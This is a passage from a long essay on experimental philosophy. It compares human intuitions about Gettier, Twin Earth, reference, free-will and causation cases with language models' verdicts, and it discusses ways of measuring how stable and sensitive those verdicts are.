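People do not consistently deny knowledge in the stories that philosophers call "Gettier cases". In one such story, Katie leaves her blue Bic pen on the coffee table and takes a shower. Two burglars break in. One steals the pen, and the other absent-mindedly leaves his own identical pen in its place. Katie still believes that there is a pen on the table, and she is right by luck. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman asked people whether she "really knows" this or "only thinks" it, and 69% chose "really knows". Turri repeated the test with 28 people and got 57%. Across that test and two slightly altered versions, 56% of 79 people attributed knowledge. That is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, whereas philosophers would expect nearly everyone to deny that Katie knows.

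Starmans and Friedman traced part of the difference to the believer's evidence. They described Corey, who reads the date 1936 on a coin and drops it in his piggy bank. While he naps, his roommate takes the coin, but the bank already held another 1936 coin that Corey doesn't know about. People tended to say that Corey still knows there is a 1936 coin in the bank if he had read the date correctly, but to deny it if the coin was really from 1938 and the date had partly rubbed off. Gettier's Smith resembles the Corey who misread the date, since he never observed the coins that make his belief true. Turri adds that the cases also differ in whether the fact that the person first perceived stays in place, and in how closely any replacement resembles it. A researcher who marked "does not know" as the correct answer to every Gettier case would mark a model wrong for agreeing with most of Starmans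 and Friedman's participants about Katie.

One could reply that people who say Katie knows have not followed the story closely enough. Turri tested this idea by telling a story on three successive screens. Robert tells his dinner guests that there is an 1804 silver dollar in his library. A thief has just stolen the one he put there, but the carpenter who built the house accidentally dropped another into the fireplace mortar. After each screen, participants said whether there was such a coin in the library when Robert spoke. In the end, 89% of the 27 people who read this story said Robert only thinks he knows. Another 25 read a version in which his own coin had merely fallen onto the rug, and 84% of them said he really knows, so telling a story in three stages does not by itself make people deny knowledge.

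Turri thinks the result supports the view that untrained readers overlook details that philosophers notice. But Katie's story and Robert's also differ in content. An identical pen replaces Katie's almost at once, whereas the coin in the mortar is unrelated to the one Robert displayed. Some of the gap between the two results may therefore come from the replacement rather than from how the stories were told.

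### A stopped clock and the wrong hospital

Machery and colleagues compared two stories that most philosophers would treat alike. In the first, Paul's wife Mary is late home, so he calls hospitals until one says it has admitted a Mary Jones. That patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. In the second, Wanda sees that a station clock reads 4:15 and concludes that this is the correct time. The clock stopped two days ago, but by coincidence it is 4:15.

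Every participant answered two questions about knowledge. The plain question offered the answers "knows" and "doesn't know". The contrast question replaced "doesn't know" with the answer that the person feels like she knows but doesn't actually know. The table shows the percentages who denied knowledge in two experiments with about 300 Americans each.

| Story and experiment | Plain question | Contrast question |
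|---|---|---|
| Hospital, first American experiment | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Clock, first American experiment | 35.3% | 63.3% |
| Hospital, second American experiment | 74.3% | 79.9% |
| Clock, second American experiment | 43.4% | 69.2% |

Most people deny that Paul knows his wife is in hospital, whichever question they answer. In Wanda's case, the majority verdict changes from "knows" to "doesn't know" when the answer options change. The story stays the same, so the verdict is unstable in this report's sense.

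The difference between the two stories is harder to interpret. Machery and colleagues regard it as a framing effect, in which irrelevant narrative details changed the verdict. But Paul relies on what someone told him and Wanda on what she sees, and Paul's false belief about which hospital his wife is in may stand out more than Wanda's false belief that the clock works. If ordinary speakers care about such differences, they are responding to the facts of the story rather than to its framing. Starmans and Friedman's distinction does not help much here, because a stopped clock gives Wanda no information about the time, yet most people who answered the plain question said that she knows it.

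The order of the stories also affected people's answers. Some participants first read about Emma, who reasonably but falsely believes that a fake diamond is real. On the plain question, 49.7% of people who read a Gettier case after Emma's story denied knowledge, compared with 61.5% of those who read the Gettier case first. A story about someone who clearly knew something had no such effect. Machery and colleagues suggest that people compare a belief with a typical case of knowledge. Rejecting Emma's belief as false may make truth seem more important in that comparison, so Paul's and Wanda's true beliefs look more like knowledge. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

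An earlier experiment by the same team, with 350 people in four countries, shows how much answers can depend on translation. On the plain question, 36.2% of the 69 Indian participants denied that Paul knows, compared with 88.4% on the contrast question. The researchers suspect that the Bengali word *jáná* covers some of what English speakers call believing. The plain question alone would have suggested a large cultural difference in the concept of knowledge, but that difference almost disappears with the contrast question.

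### Is the liquid on Twin Earth water?

For Twin Earth cases, the results depend even more on which answers people can choose from. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe let people choose among three statements: that the liquid is water, that it is not water, or that there is a sense in which it is water and also a sense in which it is "not truly water at all". Other participants read parallel stories about gold and tigers. Of the 600 people recruited, 391 answered both comprehension questions correctly. Among those who read about a liquid that looked and behaved like water, 54% chose the two-sense statement, 21% said that it was water, and 25% gave Putnam's verdict that it was not. When the liquid neither looked like water nor quenched thirst, 81% said that it was not water.

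People may have chosen the long statement because it sounded judicious. In a further experiment, Tobia and colleagues split it in two and asked 182 people to rate each half from 1 to 7. When the substance or animal had the familiar appearance, the average was 4.73 for the statement that in a sense it belonged to the kind and 4.39 for the statement that in a sense it did not. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4. The researchers infer that people have two sets of criteria for "water", one based on appearance and use and the other on underlying structure. They admit that a single graded criterion could produce similar answers, just as someone might say that a man of 5 feet 11 inches is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense.

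They also predicted that the setting would determine which criteria people used when they had to give one answer. In one version, a university rule required the science department to supply students with water for a practical test. In another, a town rule prohibited residents from making pools of water at home without approval. People were more inclined to say the liquid was water under the town's rule. The same thing happened with genetically modified salmon, both among 150 online participants and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The students spent longer on the question, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

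Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, ran three experiments and also concluded that both appearance and underlying nature are central to people's judgments. But they found that the judgments varied by degree, in proportion to how closely a new sample resembled familiar ones. This fits a graded criterion at least as well as it fits two separate senses. The two teams agree that appearance counts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to mark "not water" as simply correct.

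The strongest evidence for Putnam's view comes from Koch and Wiegmann's *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (2022). They first taught participants to distinguish what is true from what a speaker has good reason to believe, and excluded the quarter or so who failed the check questions. The rest read about Mary, who arrives on Twin Earth in 1750, points to a pond of XYZ and says that there is water in it. About 85% judged her statement false, though they were not given the option of saying that it was true in one sense and false in another. Nearly half said that Mary's word "water" referred to XYZ or to both liquids, so many of them judged her statement false while holding that her word covered the liquid in the pond. Koch and Wiegmann suggest that these people took the question about reference to be about what Mary had in mind, since the training had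 dealt only with truth.

The story then moved forward 40 years. When Mary's group had spent that time drinking XYZ and calling it "water", 40% of participants judged the same statement true, compared with 11% when the group had slept through it. With "salt" in place of "water", the figures were 53% and 16%. So even people who give Putnam's verdict at first may change it when they learn how a community has used the word, and short scenarios often leave out that history.

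None of these results directly measures the primary intension of "water", because verdicts on Putnam's story do not distinguish it from the secondary intension. The appearance-based sense that Tobia and colleagues describe differs from the primary intension, because it also covers a watery liquid on a distant planet. If people do use two senses, each must have its own primary intension.

### Stable across groups, less stable across questions

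Claims about cultural differences have also become more modest in the study of names. In Kripke's Gödel case, John knows nothing about Gödel except that he proved a famous theorem, but in the story a man called Schmidt proved it and Gödel stole the credit. Participants say which man John is talking about when he says "Gödel". An early study suggested that Westerners and East Asians had very different intuitions. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, pooled the data from this and related stories and found that 56% of Western responses and 45% of Asian responses picked the man who bore the name. The disagreement within each group was much larger than the difference between the groups. *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation* raises the possibility that ambiguous noun phrases in Chinese and Japanese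 account for some of the difference. More recent replications with over 2,000 Mandarin speakers again found a cultural difference in the Gödel case, but no consistent one for Twin Earth.

Knobe argues from results like these that people who are asked exactly the same question give surprisingly similar patterns of answers across cultures, sexes, ages and circumstances. He cites a test of fourteen cases, including Twin Earth, for which philosophers had suspected a difference between men and women. Only one case showed a difference. He also cites an analysis of 51 studies in which researchers disgusted people, for example with foul smells or dirty rooms, to see if their moral judgments would change. There was no effect after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

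Knobe's evidence is good, but his thesis is narrower than its name suggests. He treats framing effects as inconsistency between answers to different questions, so the change in verdicts about Wanda's clock is compatible with his thesis. It is still a problem for a test of concepts, because there a verdict should survive a change of wording. Order effects challenge Knobe more directly, because the question stays the same and only what comes before it changes. Machery and colleagues report an order effect in ethics that is larger than the one they found themselves. In a dilemma where pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley from several people to one, 94% found pulling the switch acceptable if they read the case first, compared with 78% if they had already read about someone who could stop the trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge.

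Training in philosophy does not seem to prevent order and framing effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave such moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and found that order and framing influenced them about as much as they influenced other academics, even when the philosophers claimed expertise on the issue. Philosophers may do better with Gettier cases, but we can't assume that an expert panel's verdicts would be free of these effects.

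### Two pulls in one person

When people split 50–50 between "water" and "not water", half may have one concept and half another, or almost everyone may feel drawn to both answers and have to pick one. Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that the second explanation is usually right for questions philosophers have long debated. In his account, one mental process produces an intuition for each side, and a separate process selects the answer when a questionnaire requires one.

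Some of his best evidence comes from letting people express both intuitions. In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, an owner gradually replaces every plank of a ship, and someone later builds a second ship from the old planks. Participants were divided when they had to say which ship was the original. But when the philosopher Vilius Dranseika let them answer that it made sense to call either ship the original, most chose that answer.

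People's answers can also change because they choose differently between competing intuitions. Suppose a town forbids people to make music at home after midnight, and a woman gets home after midnight and sings to herself almost inaudibly. She has broken the wording of the rule but not defeated its purpose. In cases like this, where wording and purpose could support different answers, participants followed the wording more when researchers offered them money for giving the same answer as another participant. The offer gave them no new information about the rule, so it probably changed how they chose between two intuitions they already had.

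Knobe calls the evidence for his hypothesis indirect and inconclusive, and he excludes questions on which philosophers overwhelmingly agree, so the hypothesis does not automatically extend to Gettier cases. The two-sense answers about Twin Earth fit it well, though Knobe was one of the researchers who collected them. The clock results are a partial check because the same people answered both questions. In the first American experiment, 35.3% denied that Wanda had knowledge on the plain question and 63.3% denied it on the contrast question, so at least 28% changed their answer between the two. These people may have had both intuitions. They may also have taken the plain question to be about how things seemed to Wanda, in which case they had only one intuition, which the contrast question brought out.

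Conflicting intuitions also changed Knobe's view of his earlier work. He now accepts Weinberg's objection that similar splits in two cultures do not show much by themselves, since something must still make individuals within each culture answer differently. But if everyone has the same conflicting intuitions, people share intuitions even where their answers differ.

### When there is no single answer to match

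The simplest way to score a language model would be to count how often it agrees with the majority of people. This works badly when people are divided. Suppose a share p of people say that Wanda knows the time, and a model says so with probability q. The chance that the model agrees with a randomly chosen person is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

On the plain question in the first American experiment, p was 0.647, so a model that always answered "knows" would agree with 64.7% of people. A model that reproduced the human split, with q equal to p, would agree with only 54.3% on average. The model that shows no sign of the disagreement therefore scores higher. If that model kept answering "knows" on the contrast question, it would be in the minority.

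An idealised verdict could also differ from the majority's, so one might try to get closer to it by making people think harder. Strong majorities gave the philosophers' verdict after reading Turri's staged story or receiving Koch and Wiegmann's training, and Knobe notes that people who do well on a test of reflective thinking are more likely to give that verdict on Gettier cases. But context affected the graduate students who judged the salmon as much as it affected everyone else. More thought may clear up misunderstandings without making someone give up one of two legitimate uses of a word.

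Some scenarios can still serve as yes-or-no tests. Large majorities deny that Paul knows his wife is in hospital, under either wording, and that a liquid with neither the look nor the chemistry of water is water. A model that disagreed would be using the words differently from most people. For Wanda's clock, researchers learn more by comparing the model's whole distribution of answers with the human one, separately for each question. For the liquid on Twin Earth, the options should include the answer that it is water in one sense but not in another. Someone who gives that answer has a definite view, so researchers should then ask which use of "water" is relevant to the study and test the model's verdicts on each use separately.

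## What language models say about philosophers' cases

Experimental philosophers have put Gettier and Twin Earth cases to thousands of people, but few if any studies appear to have tested language models on these cases directly. Related experiments deal with kinds of animals and artefacts, intentional action, free will and causation. They do not include both the "if it turns out" question and the "if it had been" question, so their results cannot distinguish a primary intension from a secondary one. Most used models from 2023 and 2024, and results may differ for current models.

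### Knowledge and water

Research on language models and knowledge usually doesn't test what models would say about cases like Gettier's. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether GPT-4 itself knows that the Earth is round, and examine how philosophers' definitions of knowledge might apply to models. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) comes closer to testing models' verdicts, with about 13,000 questions on facts, beliefs and knowledge. But a model could reject every claim to know something false and still say that Gettier's Smith, whose belief is true only by luck, has knowledge. The definition that Gettier attacked also requires truth, so distinguishing knowledge from false belief doesn't test his point.

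Philosophers have used Twin Earth to ask what a model's own words refer to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) takes the case to show that a word's history can largely determine its reference. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) extends Putnam's conclusion about "water" to two physically identical language users without senses. Even if that conclusion also holds for language models, it doesn't tell us whether a model would call XYZ water when asked.

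Putnam's Twin Earth story certainly appears in models' training data. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal experiment, asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, how they would answer a survey of philosophical views if they had opinions. One model's answer was externalism about mental content, with Twin Earth as the example. This is an opinion about a theory rather than a verdict on a case, but it suggests that a model given Putnam's original story might repeat the textbook answer. A good test would therefore need new stories with the same structure, perhaps about a metal or a fruit.

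### Raccoons, coffeepots and mops

In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gathered some early evidence about natural kinds by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two stories by the psychologist Frank Keil. In one, doctors shave and dye a raccoon, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sac of foul-smelling liquid in its body, so that it looks just like a skunk. In the other, they take a saw to a coffeepot, seal it, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food. The first story ends with the question of whether the result is a skunk or a raccoon, and the second with whether it is a coffeepot or a bird feeder.

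GPT-4 answered that the animal was still a raccoon, because the operation had not changed its genetic makeup, but that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder, because its form and purpose had changed. A rule based only on appearance would have given "skunk" and "bird feeder", and a rule based only on origin would have given "raccoon" and "coffeepot". GPT-4's pair of answers fits neither rule, which suggests that it treated animals and artefacts differently, as adults generally do.

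GPT-3.5 also answered "bird feeder", but it called the animal both a skunk and a raccoon, because it looked like one and had the genes of the other. This is much like the answer most people chose when Tobia and colleagues asked about a watery liquid with a different chemistry and let them say that it was water in one sense and not in another, so it is not clearly a failure.

These are single answers, and there was no human comparison group for the two stories. Han and colleagues also warn that the stories had probably appeared in the models' training data. Even if a model reliably answered "raccoon", that would not reveal its primary intension, because the story alters one animal and leaves all other raccoons as they are. A question parallel to the one about our lakes would be "If it turns out that the animals we call raccoons have always had quite different genes from those biologists describe,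 are they raccoons?" A model that answered no would be using "raccoon" as a name for one genetic makeup, like the imaginary system that applied "water" only to H₂O.

Zhang, She and colleagues (2023), in *You are what you're for*, studied transformations like Keil's more systematically. They tested GPT-3 and BLOOM, an openly available model, with stories that varied what a thing looked like, what it was made of and what it was for. In two experiments, purpose and material mattered more than appearance. In a third, which varied all three, purpose mattered more than material. The models' answers matched people's well in the studies that varied purpose. These priorities may not carry over to water, which nobody designed for a purpose. If they did, these models might have called XYZ water, since it does everything water does for us.

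Another experiment shows why ordinary competence with a word is not enough to establish what a model's concept covers. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) used scenarios about mops, pencils and whistles that psychologists had written for people. The scenarios varied the reason the object was made, its physical structure, the user's intention and the result of using it. In one question, the models rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was to call the object a mop. GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave qualitatively different patterns of answers, although even GPT-3 seemed to use the words competently in a separate test. Carnap raised the same possibility with *Pferd*, where two speakers can agree about every ordinary case and disagree about strange ones.

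### A thousand runs with the same answer

The Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 psychology experiments with new participants. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave 14 of these experiments to GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. None of the 14 tests a Gettier case, which would concern knowledge and luck. The items closest to philosophers' cases were a pair of trolley dilemmas and Joshua Knobe's question about whether a company executive brings about a side effect intentionally. People tend to say he does if the side effect is harmful and he doesn't if it is helpful.

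Park and colleagues could not analyse either item as planned, because GPT-3.5 answered at least one of the questions the same way in all or nearly all of its runs. They called this the "correct answer" effect, and it prevented the planned analysis of six of the 14 studies. In the remaining eight, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original findings and three from Many Labs 2.

An ideally rational speaker would always give the same answer to the same fully described case, but a model can be consistent for the wrong reason. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about its politics, it identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the answer options, it identified as liberal in 99.3%. Either set of a thousand answers would have looked like firm evidence of a political view, yet the order of the options evidently decided the answer. Most of the "correct answers" that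 the researchers tested in this way stayed the same when the order was reversed, but repeated runs in a single order could not have shown which ones would.

Low variation also makes effects look larger. Psychologists often report the difference between two groups as Cohen's d:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average answers and s is the standard deviation within the groups, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If two averages differ by one point and s is 2, d is 0.5. If the difference is the same but s is only 0.2, d is 5. In one Many Labs 2 study, people judged a cheaper gift from an expensive category, such as a costly scarf, more generous than a dearer gift from a cheap category, such as a cheap coat. The effect had a d of 0.78 among people and 9.25 for GPT-3.5. The d values alone do not show whether the model saw a bigger difference between the gifts or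 just varied less in its answers.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*. They repeated eight experiments on moral and legal concepts with models from four companies (GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b). Agreement with people varied across experiments, and GPT-4 came closest overall. But even when a model's answers correlated strongly with people's, it tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because its answers varied less. The researchers had tried to avoid this low variation by setting high temperatures, including 1.2 for GPT-4.

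A model that answers a yes-or-no question the same way every time can exaggerate how much a feature of the case affects people's verdicts. Suppose 70% of people say that a person who broke a rule caused an accident, and 40% say so when he broke no rule. A model that always says yes in the first case and no in the second has the direction right and agrees with the majority both times, but it turns a difference of 30 percentage points into one of 100. For a goal term, a feature that only makes people more likely to reach a verdict could settle the verdict for the model.

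Newer work supports this, at least for moral questions. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decisions (cited in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, 2026). The graduate student Nicole Meister, quoted by Stanford University (2025), says that models can "misportray and flatten a lot of groups". Her team got more realistic answers by showing the model how a group's opinions were distributed on a related question. This helps the model imitate the group, but it is less useful for finding out what verdicts the model gives without such help.

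### Free will in a deterministic world

Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including every decision. Compatibilists hold that people could still be free and morally responsible if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Experimental philosophers test which view people share by describing a deterministic world and asking whether someone in it is responsible for what he does.

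This works only if people understand the description, and many don't. Inarimori (2025), in *Philosophical Intuitions in the Free Will Debate*, discusses two common mistakes. Some readers fail to grasp that a person in a deterministic world could not have acted otherwise, given the same past and laws. Others think determinism means that people's thoughts and wishes make no difference to what they do. Someone who makes either mistake is judging a different scenario from the one the researcher described. In a large experiment with a new scenario, Inarimori found that many people who understood determinism gave compatibilist verdicts, at least about specific immoral acts. Their verdicts about responsibility were also closely related to their desire to see the person punished.

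*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* gave language models questions of this kind. The models understood the scenarios better than human participants did, especially the deterministic ones. But their verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers framed the case and ordered the questions. The paper concludes that models are not yet reliable sources of philosophical intuitions and would need substantial technical improvement.

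The models understood the cases but still gave unstable verdicts, so good comprehension does not guarantee stable verdicts, and careless reading may not be why people's verdicts are unstable. Asking each question in a new session removes the effect of order, but the effect of framing needs a different remedy because framing is part of the scenario itself.

### Which event was the cause?

Causation allows a more detailed comparison, because psychologists have identified many features that affect people's verdicts. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 papers. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks under their weight. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break, even though it would not have broken without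 Suzy's weight.

Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people online. They classed a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of the answers were "yes", and otherwise as "yes" or "no". They sorted the models' answers into the same three classes and counted how often the classes matched. The table compares three of the models with imaginary systems that always give the same answer. The scores for those systems follow from the number of stories in each class.

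| System | Causal stories: agreement with people | Moral dilemmas: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-v3) | 41.3% | 20.2% |
| Claude v1 | 36.1% | 37.1% |
| Always "yes" | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| Always "no" | 34.7% | 16.1% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 31.9% | 46.8% |

GPT-4 had the highest agreement with people of all the models on both sets, but on the moral dilemmas it scored below a system that called every story ambiguous. The margin of error on that score is about nine percentage points, so the two may be equal. The three-way score is harsh, because a model that confidently answers "yes" gets no credit when people are evenly divided. Nie and colleagues therefore also left out the ambiguous stories and measured how well the models separated stories to which people said "yes" from those to which people said "no", on a scale where 0.5 is chance and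 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.74 on the moral dilemmas and 0.61 on the causal stories, so it partly matched people's moral verdicts and matched their causal verdicts less well.

The researchers also estimated how much each feature, such as whether the person broke a rule, affected the verdicts. They calculated the average change in the probability of a "yes" when that feature changed. The features affected the models' verdicts quite differently from people's. This matters because two respondents can agree about a case for different reasons. If people blame Billy because he wasn't allowed on the horse, a model that always picks the most recent event will also pick Billy, since he got on last. If Suzy were the one breaking the rule instead, people would blame her, but the model would still pick Billy.

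Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, took a more abstract approach. Philosophers of causation draw small networks of "neurons" that make each other fire or stop each other from firing. In a well-known example, neuron C makes D fire, which makes E fire. Neuron A would have made E fire through B, but C blocks that route. Most people say that C caused E to fire and A did not. Yet without C, E would still have fired, because A would have triggered it through B. The example therefore refutes the simple theory that an effect would never have happened without its cause.

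Vervoort and Nikolaev turned 25 diagrams of this kind into text that described the connections without the word "cause". They asked the models whether the last event occurs and what causes it to occur or not. They tested two versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, then compared DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini in February 2025. They report that these systems could already identify causes correctly in cases that philosophers hotly debate.

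The experiment had no human participants. For diagrams discussed in a standard book on causation by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, the answer key used the answer that Paul and Hall considered intuitive. For the rest, Vervoort and Nikolaev relied on their own judgment. They also proposed a new definition of "cause" that yields every answer in the key, and they say that the models' performance prompted them to look for such a definition. The models may therefore have influenced the standard used to judge them, although they did not influence the book's verdicts. The reported ChatGPT answers come from a single run. Vervoort and Nikolaev describe the answers as relatively stable over time and the study as a small-scale illustration of a method.

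Success on the diagrams would also be compatible with MoCa's less favorable results. Neurons cannot break rules, so the diagrams leave out the rule-breaking that makes people single out Billy. Philosophers who think that blame distorts people's causal verdicts will prefer to test models on the diagrams, while those who think that the ordinary meaning of "cause" is partly about what someone should have done will prefer the stories. The two tests rest on different views of what the word means, and a model's score on one is little guide to its score on the other.

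### Predicting people's verdicts or improving on them

Researchers give models philosophers' cases for two reasons. Some want to predict what people would say without running surveys, which are slow and expensive. For them, any difference from human answers is an error. Others hope that models' verdicts could be better evidence than people's, in which case a difference might be an improvement. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* calls this second use "non-predictive".

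Some impressive results support using language models to predict people's responses. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* describes how GPT-4 simulated a representative sample of Americans in experiments covering 476 treatments, such as messages intended to change opinions. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, and it was as accurate as human experts. It did equally well on studies published after its training, so its accuracy did not simply come from having the results in its training data.

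A correlation of this kind can be high even if the model exaggerates effects in the way Almeida and colleagues found. If the real effects in three experiments are 5, 10 and 20 percentage points and a model predicts 15, 30 and 60, the correlation is a perfect 1, though every prediction is three times the real effect. A model can also get an effect right and the verdict wrong. Suppose a change in a story raises the share of people who say "she knows" from 20% to 30%, and raises the model's from 80% to 90%. The effect is the same, but most people deny that she knows and the model usually says that she does. The size of the change may be all that matters for studying persuasion, but the verdict itself matters more for testing what "knowledge" covers.

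Critics of the predictive approach doubt that success in known experiments will carry over to new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models do not react as people do to small changes in wording that alter the meaning, and that models differ substantially from one another. It gives cases where even Centaur, a model trained specifically to simulate participants in psychology experiments, fails to respond as people do. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025) adds that researchers must collect enough human answers to check a simulation before they can rely on it, which removes much of the saving of using models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that researchers also disagree about what would count as a successful check.

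A more modest proposal is to combine a human sample with many simulated answers and use the human answers to correct the simulated ones. *Validating language models as study participants* reports that this has increased effective sample size by no more than about 15% in the few demonstrations so far. With a 15% gain, a survey of 200 people would be about as precise as a survey of 230. That is worthwhile if simulated answers cost almost nothing, but researchers would still need the human sample.

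The non-predictive use starts from the fact that people misread scenarios and let irrelevant details influence their answers. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* argues that if a model avoided both problems, its verdicts could be better evidence for philosophical purposes than human verdicts. Inarimori makes the same conditional claim. This claim fits the idea of an idealised verdict, and the free-will results suggest that models already meet part of the condition. They do not yet meet the rest, because framing and order still affect their verdicts.

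Even if a model met both conditions, its disagreements with people would be hard to interpret. Researchers can check its comprehension against the text of the scenario, but the text doesn't say whether the person in it is responsible. A model that has understood the story and disagrees with people may have avoided their mistake, or it may be using the word "responsible" for something slightly different. An idealised verdict is the one a speaker would give with the same concept but without her errors. A model that makes no errors could still give a different verdict, because its concept may differ from hers.

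Inarimori concludes that ordinary people's intuitions should still count most in the debate about free will. Philosophers' intuitions may be reliable, but the debate exists because they conflict, so they can't settle it. In Inarimori's view, researchers should allow for people's misunderstandings and investigate the psychological processes behind their verdicts, with some help from philosophers' and models' intuitions. The argument is persuasive for a debate in which each side claims that ordinary people agree with it. It is less persuasive when a philosopher wants to know what free will is and doesn't mind if most people are wrong about it.

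Researchers could combine the two uses in a test by dividing human participants into those who understood a scenario and those who did not, and comparing a model's verdicts with each group's. If, across many scenarios, the model agreed with the people who understood, that would be evidence that it applies the same concept with fewer misreadings. If it disagreed with both groups, better comprehension could not explain the difference. The result would be harder to interpret in cases about free will, where people who understand determinism may hold a wrongdoer responsible partly because they want to see him punished. A model that disagreed with them might have a different concept of responsibility, or the same concept without the wish to punish.

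## Stability under rephrasing and sensitivity to real changes

Language models understood the free-will cases well, but framing still affected their verdicts. Anyone who treats verdicts as evidence of a concept therefore has to test them for both stability and sensitivity. A verdict is stable if it stays the same when the wording, order or format changes but the described facts do not. It is sensitive if it changes when a fact that matters to the concept changes.

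Suppose Ruth reads 4:15 from a working station clock, and a model answers that she knows the time. Replacing "station clock" with "clock at the station" should make no difference. Adding that the clock is an hour fast should change the verdict, because nobody can know something false.

A program that always answered "no" would pass the first test and fail the second. A program that tossed a coin would change its verdict after half of the relevant changes of fact and half of the rewordings. Researchers can detect both programs with the difference s − f, where s is the share of relevant changes of fact that change the verdict and f is the share of rewordings that do. The difference is 0 for both and 1 for a respondent whose verdicts change exactly when they should. Researchers still need the agreement score to check whether the verdicts are right, because a program that answered "knows" whenever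 the right verdict was "doesn't know", and vice versa, would also get 1.

### Which changes leave the question the same

Some rewordings are meant to preserve the meaning of the question and its answers, such as using synonyms or a different separator between the story and the question. Others change what the answer word means. If "Does Ruth know the time?" becomes "Does Ruth not know the time?", "yes" expresses the verdict that "no" did before, so the researcher has to convert answers into verdicts before comparing them. Reversing the order of the options shows whether the model favours the first option, or a letter such as "B", regardless of the option's content.

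A paraphrase can also change the question by accident. "If it turns out that our lakes hold XYZ" introduces the primary question about water, and "If our lakes had held XYZ" introduces the secondary one, though the two phrases look interchangeable. Anyone who uses a program to write hundreds of paraphrases needs to check that none of them turns one question into the other.

Changing the point of view is less clearly just a rephrasing. In a thought experiment the writer stipulates the facts, so readers have no reason to doubt them. But if Ruth tells the story herself and asks "Do I know the time?", she may be wrong about the clock. Translation causes a similar difficulty because the nearest word in another language may cover different cases, as the Bengali verb in the hospital story showed. A changed verdict may then be correct for the new word.

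Studies have to separate all of these effects from random sampling. If a model answers "knows" with probability q, two runs of the same prompt give different verdicts with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% at q = 0.9. If a study ran each wording once and found that 18% of verdicts had changed, chance alone might explain the result.

### Counting flips

The table shows invented results for five stories about Ruth. Each cell gives the number of "knows" verdicts in ten runs, counted after converting the answers to questions that contain "not".

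| Ruth's evidence | Original wording | Synonyms | Options reversed | Question with "not" | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working clock | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A clock that is an hour fast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| None; she guesses correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| A friend's accurate watch | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A stopped clock that happens to be right | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

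The flip rate is how often the majority verdict in a cell with one of the three altered wordings differs from the majority verdict in the cell with the original wording. This happens in 3 of the 15 comparisons (20%). Chance does not explain this, because only 4 of the 200 runs (2%) disagree with the majority in their own cell.

A model that flipped once on each of three stories would also produce this 20%. Here all the flips concern the stopped clock, where the other three wordings each reverse a unanimous verdict. Pooling the 40 runs on that story is even more misleading. It gives 11 "knows" verdicts, or 28%, which looks like a fairly firm "doesn't know" but is not close to the result for any of the four wordings.

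Wording also affects models' results on ordinary tasks. *State of What Art?* (2024) compared 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed the models' scores and rankings. In *ProSA* (2024), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues added that research often overlooks how much the answer to a single item varies with wording.

Averaging can create a pattern that none of the separate results contains. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They switched off the models' reasoning, read the probabilities of the possible answers, and tried to derive a ranking of moral principles from six sets of stories. Reversing the order of each pair changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons between rankings. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in three of its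 six sets. When they averaged over all sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same orderly ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

### Is installing a trampoline landscaping?

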